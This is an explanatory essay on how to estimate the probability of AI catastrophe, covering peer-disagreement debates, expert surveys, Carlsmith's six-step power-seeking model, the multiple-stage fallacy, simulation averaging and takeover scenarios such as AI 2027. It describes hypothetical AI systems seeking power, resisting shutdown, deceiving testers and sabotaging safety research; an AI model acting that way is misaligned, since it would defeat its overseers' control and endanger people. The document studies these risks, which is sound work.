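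In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose two peers, Ana and Ben, study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. Ana reads it correctly and says 20%, while Ben misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, which gives his mistake as much weight as her sound reasoning. If both had misread the evidence and said 80%, neither would have to move, and their shared mistake would count as reasonable. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, they should consider the original evidence along with each other's opinions, so Ben should move further than Ana.

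The obvious reply is that Ana cannot tell from her own point of view that she is the one who got it right. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* takes Kelly's objection seriously but still concludes that something close to equal weight must be correct. The dispute makes little difference to a complete outsider, who cannot assess the evidence and must rely on the experts' opinions. For people who have studied the case for AI catastrophe, it determines whether they should give their own conclusion more weight than a peer's.

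Elga denies that the equal weight view requires people to suspend judgment on nearly every interesting question, even though well-informed friends disagree about most of them. He argues that people who disagree about a large question usually disagree about many connected ones too, so they may have no reason to regard each other as peers. A worried researcher could easily abuse this argument by discounting everyone who disagrees with her about timelines, then everyone who disagrees about control, until only worried people were left. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes Elga's safeguard, which is to start from the probability you had before thinking the disputed claim through. This rules out inferring from someone's estimate of 1% that she doesn't understand the problem.

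Applying the equal weight view to itself also creates a problem. A supporter who considers Kelly, who rejects it, a peer would have to become less sure that it is correct. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, responds by making an exception for disagreements about disagreement.

### The case for modesty and the case against

Effective altruists and the overlapping rationalist community around the forum LessWrong had the same dispute in 2017. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than any other peer's, and less than a real expert's. Suppose Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges, have discussed a claim thoroughly and still give it probabilities of 80% and 40%. An onlooker who knows only this should say 60%. Adam should too, because he has no better reason than the onlooker to think his judgement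 is more reliable than Beatrice's. His 80% already reflects his arguments, so giving them extra weight would count them twice.

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) replies that modesty makes people throw away evidence about their own reliability. Someone who is awake shouldn't assign a one-third chance to being asleep just because dreamers often believe they are awake. She has evidence that a dreamer lacks, even if the dreamer would say the same thing. Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, since most of humanity does.

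Lewis gives God's existence a probability of about 10%. He reaches this figure by discounting the views of ordinary believers, because they did not form their beliefs independently, and those of philosophers of religion, because religious people are more likely to enter the field. He concedes that adjustments like these start to resemble judging the question itself, which modesty was supposed to avoid.

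Yudkowsky accepts deference in some cases. He once spent about two months scripting a class on reasoning, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to try improvising it, and the script failed. After that he was reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons, because he had seen that her judgment was better than his.

The positions lead to very different results for someone whose own model of AI gives an extreme answer:

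| Position | Own model gives 90% | Own model gives 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Elga, with one peer at 10% | 50% | about 5% |
| Lewis, with 100 peers whose mean is 10% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Kelly | depends on how well the model reflects the evidence | depends on the same thing |
| Yudkowsky | may stay near 90%, with good grounds for trusting her own reasoning | may stay near 0.1%, on the same condition |

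(The numbers are simple averages. The geometric mean of odds would give about 1% instead of 5%.)

With 100 peers, modesty leaves the two modellers less than one percentage point apart, so their work barely affects what they believe. Yudkowsky's position could let both keep their answers, but at least one of them must be badly wrong, and his position gives an onlooker no way to tell which. Lewis thinks that even the best contrarians are wrong more often than right, though they do better than chance. This is only his impression, but it puts the burden on anyone whose estimate is 90% or 0.1% to explain why so many others missed what they saw. The worried modeller can reply that most AI researchers have barely considered the question, and the unworried one that the people who study it were worried before they started.

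### Who the experts are

Lewis gives an example of how much depends on choosing the right experts. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that anyone could soon make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Someone who wanted to defer had to know whether the question was one of chemistry or nuclear physics. Similarly, the right experts on whether AI will destroy humanity might be people who build AI, people who study its dangers, or experts on war and politics.

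The choice is harder because people sort themselves into these professions partly by how worried they are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 graduate students are worried about AI catastrophe. Of the worried students, 10% go into safety research and 20% go to work building AI. Of the others, 1% go into safety research and 40% go to work building AI. The safety field then has 20 worried people and 8 unworried ones, so 71% of it is worried. The builders include 40 worried people and 320 unworried ones, so 11% of them are worried. The two professions would disagree sharply even if nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

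*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar contrast in a survey of real experts. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

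Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. There was a larger difference between people who were familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and people who were not. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

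Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research, perhaps because public debate presents the danger as a scene from *Terminator*. If so, those sceptics have not considered the main arguments, and their low estimates deserve less weight.

The causation could also run the other way, with worry leading people to read the safety literature. According to Lewis, most philosophers of religion believe in God, while most philosophers do not, yet few atheists would conclude from this that they haven't read enough theology. The concerned people in Field's survey also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally attribute their concern to ignorance.

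The safety researchers alone could account for most of the correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. If they rated their own knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher on the five-point scale than everyone else rated theirs, the correlation would be about −0.18 even if knowing the idea made no difference among the rest.

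To test the first explanation more directly, Field randomly gave each survey participant one of four short texts. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to establish an effect, and responses to all four texts were similar. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though people can't learn a subject in a few minutes' reading. A better test would follow students from before they chose a speciality, to see whether they were worried before they learned about the subject.

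### If everyone defers

Deference works only if somebody else has looked at the question. Lewis recognises that a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything, so he distinguishes the probability that your own reasoning supports from the one you hold after considering other people's views, and recommends giving the first in public. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie independently arrive at 80%, 40% and 40%. The mean is 53%. If Beatrice hears Adam's figure and reports 60% instead, the mean rises to 60% without any new evidence, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times and Beatrice's counts half.

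A reader commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated the problem with a crowd of people who guess the weight of a cow one after another. Each person combines the average guess so far with his own observation:

guess = D × (average so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

where D is the degree of deference. The more people deferred, the longer the crowd took to approach the true weight. If the first person relies only on his own eyes, the rule implies that 1,000 people with D at 50% are about as accurate as 340 independent observers. With D at 90%, they are worth fewer than four.

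Respondents to AI surveys rarely say which of Lewis's two probabilities they are reporting, so the surveys probably average the two together. In 2017 Lewis complained that effective altruists and rationalists deferred far too readily to a few "thought leaders". If many safety researchers still do, the high estimates in their field reflect the thinking of fewer people than the number of respondents suggests. The same is true of low estimates if the researchers giving them assume that someone else has checked.

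A pooled number therefore provides no more evidence than the independent models it is based on. If a thousand respondents all took their figures from five people who had worked through the problem, an outsider would do better to ask those five, who could also explain their reasoning.

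## Models that multiply the steps to catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is one of the few people who have published a probability for every step on a route to AI catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at something that confers power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help those plans. If such a system has the wrong objectives, it has a reason to seek power and to resist the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, in which the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

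He divides the route into six claims, estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
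| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Steps 3 and 5 lower the estimate most. At step 3, Carlsmith expects developers to find it very hard to give a system exactly the right objectives, because they select systems by their behaviour and do not directly control or understand their objectives. But imperfect objectives cause this kind of harm only if the system meets a situation in which it seeks power, and he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Ordinary testing should also expose many dangerous systems before deployment, unless they deceive their testers. At step 5, he notes that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane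 Katrinas, which is far short of losing control of the world. But a society that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as rough. The result ranges from about 1% with his most optimistic inputs to about 40% with his most pessimistic. He would also add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not need all six steps, for example if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

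In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. The result doubles if each of the first five estimates rises by only about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain gets 9.9% by multiplying the other four.

A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means 95% confidence that none will happen, which seemed far too high. Carlsmith had tried to guard against such framing effects. In an appendix, he restates the argument in terms of survival and in a shorter version with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%. All the versions give about 5%, but he deliberately kept his figures consistent, so their agreement is not an independent check.

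### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave an overall probability. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire they answered, explained that even rough probabilities were better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Their answers ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to above 77%, and half were 2% or lower.

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment also put the six claims to superforecasters. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Here are the superforecasters' figures beside his own and those of two reviewers with very different views, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

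| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
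| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Thorstad's result is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and steps 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of 32,000. Thorstad doubted that such systems would seek power at all. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* later disputed mathematical arguments that they would.

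The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, giving a 42% chance that all three would hold, compared with his 21%. But their combined probability for the last three was about fifty times lower than his. They thought dangerous systems quite likely but expected people to limit the damage. Part of the gap comes from whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith points out is largely an ethical question. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% on that step, the product of their six probabilities would have been 0.5%. The rest of the gap is mostly about how well people would contain dangerous systems, and the two sides can look for evidence on that.

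The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians for each step. These figures can be consistent, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first answers 20% and 90%, the second 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But the first two people each put the probability of both steps at 18%, so the median overall estimate is 18%.

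Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on long-range questions was unproven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that their numbers should make him somewhat less confident in his view, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

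### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each and arrived at a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of them. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but his odds on prediction markets were 75%.

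This example comes from *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which sets out Yudkowsky's complaint that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. He concludes that nobody should use the method. According to the entry, Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had got through four stages would still have no better than an even chance at the fifth.

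Multiplication itself is not the problem. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and the same holds for six. If the answer is wrong, either somebody has put in the wrong conditional probabilities or the outcome can also come about in other ways.

A simple case shows how large the first error can be. Six steps at 60% each give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Now suppose a forecaster is unsure what kind of world she lives in. In a fragile world each step has a 90% chance, in a robust world each has a 30% chance, and she considers the two worlds equally likely. Taken alone, every step still has a 60% chance. But the probability of all six is

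½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = ½ × 0.5314 + ½ × 0.0007 = 26.6%

which is almost six times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the fragile world, where the steps tend to happen together.

Multiplying would have given her the right answer if she had updated her odds after each step. Each step is three times as probable in the fragile world as in the robust one, so each one that happens triples the odds that her world is fragile.

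| Step | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 89.8% |

The last column multiplies to 26.6%. The mistake is to write 60% in every row.

This mistake is easy to make because a conditional probability requires the forecaster to imagine having learned things that she now considers unlikely. To answer Carlsmith's fifth question, she has to picture a world in which companies have deployed systems that seek power, the early warnings have not stopped them, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. She then has to ask what she would have learned from those events about the competence of governments and the difficulty of control. It is much easier to rely on her current sense of whether humanity could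 contain a rogue AI. Even if she imagines that world properly, an answer such as 89% may look overconfident to someone taught to avoid overconfidence.

The steps can also work against each other, and ignoring this makes the product too high. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into banning the systems responsible. Step 5 would then be less likely after step 4 than if the damage had built up unnoticed. The arithmetic doesn't determine which of these effects is stronger for AI.

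### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was the reviewer who answered "above 77%". In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. Soares's own probabilities for the steps in the three-step version are 85%, 95% and 95%.

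Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many things to happen. Being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery, is improbable because all three events must happen. The modeller has to choose steps that match what the outcome requires. He thinks AI catastrophe needs at least three: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is hard, and people fail. If a hidden factor connects the steps, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, a good model should make that factor a separate step.

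This answers the suspicion that Carlsmith padded the argument to make the number smaller, but it doesn't show that his 40% at step 5 takes full account of steps 1 to 4. He partly concedes this in his replies. He was already considering a change to step 5, because trillion-dollar damage and total disempowerment might occur together more often than he had allowed. Soares thinks very few systems could cause the first but not the second, so the world would probably not get a trillion-dollar disaster as a warning.

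They also disagree about how people would respond to such a warning. Soares calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that it will not even end the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith expects that an AI that killed 50 million people before being stopped would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He points to the strong public reaction to the far smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Both argue from real cases, and historians and political scientists could add many more.

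Soares has another objection, which applies however many steps there are. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, so survival gets the remaining probability. One could equally well say that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. In Soares's illustration, a cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5%. The same moderate way of estimating leads to opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps.

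Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If it survives in half of the worlds that lack at least one of them, the chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 61%. But catastrophe could also happen even if some conditions on his own list fail, and he agrees that his product is a lower bound. He doubts, though, that the routes it leaves out account for much of the probability.

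*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) raises a related difficulty for models in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection fail. Because of how the layers are related, even someone with no opinion about the individual layers should put the risk higher than they might at first. Adding up separate routes to catastrophe can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that ten supposedly independent routes, each with a probability of 10%, give a combined probability of 65%.

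### Do people really answer too low?

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers. In a few cases, the same people have estimated the risk both by multiplying six steps and in some other way.

| Who | Product of six steps | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77% (three steps) |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% (overall) |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% (overall) |
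| 42 people in a 2022 survey | 18.7% | 23.2% (overall) |

In every row the six-step figure is lower, as the theory predicts. Soares took his own result as a sign that even he had not fully escaped the fallacy. However, the six-step figures in the last two rows are products of group medians or averages, which can differ from the group's overall estimate even if everyone reasons well. Kokotajlo's overall figure may also include disasters that the six steps leave out. That leaves only the gap between Soares's two quick estimates, which is small. Most of the other reviewers gave overall figures that match the product of their steps, so those figures can't be used to test for a bias.

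Even a consistent gap between the two estimates would not show which is more accurate. People may underestimate the later steps when they take them one at a time, or overestimate a vivid disaster when they consider it whole. Researchers could test this on ordinary questions with known outcomes by asking a random half of the forecasters for the probability of each step and the other half for the overall probability. The fallacy is a reason to recheck the later steps in Carlsmith's model, but it does not justify replacing 5% with a higher figure based on intuition alone.

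### Putting uncertainty into the inputs

Carlsmith's model uses one number for each step, though he was unsure of all of them. In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates tried to build that uncertainty into the calculation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the risk at about 15% if advanced AI was built, and offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimate. Bates concluded that the best estimate was about 1.6%.

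He first searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for every step between the present and catastrophe. He found eleven, which were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. He then asked the forums' readers about six similar steps, on the assumption that somebody does build AI with general human-level abilities. Forty-two people replied, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His calculation went as follows:

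1. For the first step, pick one respondent's answer at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other five steps, choosing again from all the respondents each time.
3. Multiply the six answers. The product is one "synthetic" estimate of the risk, which Bates treats as one world that we might live in.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at how the results are spread.

Just over half of the 5,000 simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised them using the geometric mean of odds, the pooling rule that gives great weight to very small probabilities, and got 1.6%.

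Many of the simulated worlds are safe because a single low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Suppose that at each step just one respondent in twenty gives an answer below 3%. The chance of drawing at least one such answer in six steps is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, so about 26% of the simulated worlds will fall below 3% for this reason alone.

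### How much of the 1.6% comes from the averaging

The simulation does not in fact lower the expected risk. If the inputs are independent, as they are when somebody draws them separately at random, the mean of their product equals the product of their means:

E(X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆) = E(X₁) × E(X₂) × … × E(X₆)

This formula does not include the spread of the answers. In Bates's survey the average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. The ordinary mean of the simulated worlds should therefore be about 18.7%, however much the respondents disagreed.

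Suppose a model has only two steps, and at each of them half of the respondents say 90% and half say 10%. The average answer is 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. Drawing one answer at random for each step produces four kinds of world equally often, with risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The risk is below 10% in three quarters of the worlds, but the mean is still 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 12.5%, half as much, and with six steps the difference can be much larger.

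An employee of the FTX Foundation made this objection in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, and gave the ordinary mean of the simulations as 9.65%, well below 18.7%. With 5,000 draws, chance alone should not move the mean by more than about one percentage point, so the published simulations and the table of averages cannot have used exactly the same inputs. Bates puts the simple average at perhaps 15%. On any of these figures, the mean is between 6 and 12 times the headline estimate of 1.6%. That low estimate results from the choice of summary rather than from multiplying uncertain numbers.

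The ordinary mean is the right summary of a set of possible worlds for anyone who wants a probability to act on. The same commenter gives the example of a bet that you are equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, so your overall chance is 25%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, you gain $5 on average and should take it. The geometric mean of odds would put your chance at 9%, and you would wrongly turn the bet down.

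Bates replies that the geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to pool forecasts, but that the choice of average was never his main point, and he would rather people looked at the whole distribution. Using the geometric mean is reasonable if the 5,000 results are opinions. But his preferred conclusion, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, treats the results as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk. In that case, the overall risk has to be the ordinary mean.

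His method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations. It works better there because a large expected number of civilisations is compatible with a good chance that there are none. Suppose a coin toss decided whether our galaxy would contain ten billion other civilisations or none. The expected number would be five billion, but finding none would be no surprise, because the chance of that is one half. Bates's simulations instead contain probabilities of a single event, and the average of those probabilities is the probability of the event.

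### Mixing answers from different people

The random draws also remove the correlation between each person's answers. Kokotajlo was worried at every step, and Thorstad gave low figures at four of the six. A simulated world that combines one's third answer with the other's fifth represents nobody's view. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report show how much this can matter. Eleven people, counting Carlsmith and Soares, gave a precise figure for each of the six steps. If each person multiplies their own figures, the mean of the eleven results is 15.9%. Averaging the answers to each step first and then multiplying gives 7.4%, which is also what the simulation would give on average. Mixing the answers roughly halves the estimate, as it did with the fragile and robust worlds. Neither figure is a good estimate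 of the risk, since eleven invited reviewers are not a representative group and their mean depends heavily on the two most worried.

Bates's attention to the whole distribution is still useful for deciding what to study. Whether an AI that had begun to cause serious damage could go on to disempower humanity was one of the steps that best distinguished his safest simulated worlds from his most dangerous ones. The self-described experts gave this step 75.9% on average, compared with 57.0% among all respondents, and this gap accounts for more than half of the difference between the two groups' products. Carlsmith's 40% for the step is eight times the superforecasters' 5%, the largest ratio between them on any step. Carlsmith's model gives the step a single line, but anyone who wants to justify a number there has to describe how people would try to regain control and what would make them fail.

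## Scenarios of catastrophe and of survival

Anyone who describes how people might lose control of AI, or regain it, is writing a scenario. A single scenario, however detailed, does not yield a probability of catastrophe. A set of them can, if the cases don't overlap and leave nothing out, so that exactly one of them will happen. A forecaster can then add up the cases as she would for "built" and "not built", multiplying the probability of each case, its weight w, by the risk of catastrophe within it, r:

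P(catastrophe) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here is an invented example about existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. "Superhuman AI" means AI that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work. An advance is "fast" if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within a year.

| Case | Weight | Risk within the case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superhuman AI | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
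| Somebody builds it under an international slowdown | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Somebody builds it without a slowdown, and the advance is gradual | 35% | 20% | 7.0% |
| Somebody builds it without a slowdown, and the advance is fast | 20% | 55% | 11.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.8% |

The fast case has a fifth of the weight but accounts for more than half of the total risk. Suppose the forecaster learns that AI is already speeding up AI research, and doubles this weight to 40%. If she takes the extra 20 points from the first case, the total rises to 30.6%. If she takes them from the gradual case, it rises only to 26.8%, because that case was already fairly dangerous. Moving weight between two cases changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between their risks.

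Carlsmith's six steps follow one route to catastrophe, whereas a full set of cases covers every route. But the risk within each case is still a judgment, like the expert panel's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. A forecaster who cannot defend 55% for the fast case can divide it again, for example by whether anyone has learned to check an AI's goals. She can keep dividing until she reaches cases she has evidence about, but she may never reach them.

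### One researcher's breakdown

In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano published a breakdown of his views because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and his answer depended on exactly what they asked. He estimated the probabilities of outcomes directly, without separate weights and risks. His figures imply five outcomes that do not overlap. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

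| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans do not die in that time | 11% |
| Most humans die without an AI takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

A journalist could accurately report Christiano's p(doom) as 20% (most humans die), 22% (AI takes over) or 46% (any of the first four rows). The 22% is the sum of 15% for takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build later.

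Christiano said his figures were precise to only half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Only the 15% related to his job, and he advised readers not to defer even to that. The breakdown makes his answers consistent with one another, which most published estimates are not, but it doesn't give other people a reason to believe them.

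The table also leaves out an assumption that matters more than any single row, which is that people will respond to the danger. Christiano's 15% chance that human-built AI takes over depends largely on this. In the discussion that followed, he said he would raise it to about 50% if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, since companies would want their products to behave.

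One reader replied with a breakdown that reserved a third of the probability for futures outside the reader's categories. The categories themselves added up to 31% for doom and 36% for a good outcome. The overall p(doom) is therefore 31% if the unknown third is entirely safe, 46% if it is as dangerous as the rest, and 64% if it is entirely disastrous. Most forecasters reserve nothing for futures they have not imagined, so they implicitly assume that those futures are impossible or no more dangerous than average.

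### Routes to extinction, routes to survival

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways AI might kill everyone, sorted by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrates each with a short story. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was moving into AI safety.

| Who intends to kill | Illustration |
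|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer one border violation with another until the whole world is at war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until it works |
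| AI systems | AI systems that run companies build an economy without people, then use humans as raw material |

The five routes cover every way AI could lead to the killing of nearly all humans, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. The routes can overlap, for example if states start a war and an AI finishes it. To prevent double counting, Critch and Tsimerman assign each event to the first route on the list that fits. Changing the order would change each route's share but not the total. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and their list excludes permanent disempowerment and extinction through falling birth rates.

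Without a rule like theirs, adding up a list of dangers gives too high a total. If two dangers each have a 10% chance but would always occur together, the combined risk is 10%, not 20%. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect most real risks to combine misuse, misaligned AI and strains on society. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit any single category. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) describes four overlapping families of disaster: misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of power to authoritarian countries. He adds a fifth, the "hot mess", in which many factors together ruin things and no single event is to blame. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be in this way, although this scenario is the least specific of the five.

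One can also start from scenarios in which humanity survives. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could last the next few thousand years and raises a difficulty for each.

| Survival story | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | Rapid progress, and the money and talent devoted to more of it |
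| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Everyone would have to agree, though each competitor gains by continuing |
| Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Humans and AI compete for resources, and humans plan to control AI |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | The more powerful the systems, the more reliable the safeguards must be |

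Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. If every story has a 50% chance of success, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With a 10% chance each, it is 66%, and with 90% each, 0.01%. The last two results differ by a factor of 6,561. (Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but those chances, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of three.)

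Cappelen and colleagues conclude that p(doom) is probably at least 5%, because anything lower requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, just to get the total down to 5%. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying how humanity will survive. But the moderate optimist's 6.25% depends on the number of stories. Adding a fifth story at 50% would reduce it to 3.1%. One candidate is a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues reasonably treat this as a special case of oversight, but another writer could list it separately and halve the estimate.

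### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to work through one future in detail. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, from the first few months to the end, then scrapped it and started again. In the story, a leading American company automates programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. The company's AI systems improve themselves until, about a year later, they are far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

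The story has two endings. If the race continues, AI systems with their own goals gradually take charge of the economy and the military, and in 2030 kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the company slows down, it switches to a safer way of building AI and succeeds in aligning the AI, though it has only a few months to check the result.

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said the team tried to choose the most likely option on the most important points, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. It then filled in details that it knew were improbable. He thinks the team gave the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The exact story must be less likely than any one of its details. Ten independent details with a 50% chance each would reduce its probability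 to about 0.1%. The team knows that the exact story will almost certainly not happen. A forecaster can still use it to represent a broader case, such as a fast advance without a slowdown, and estimate the probability of that case.

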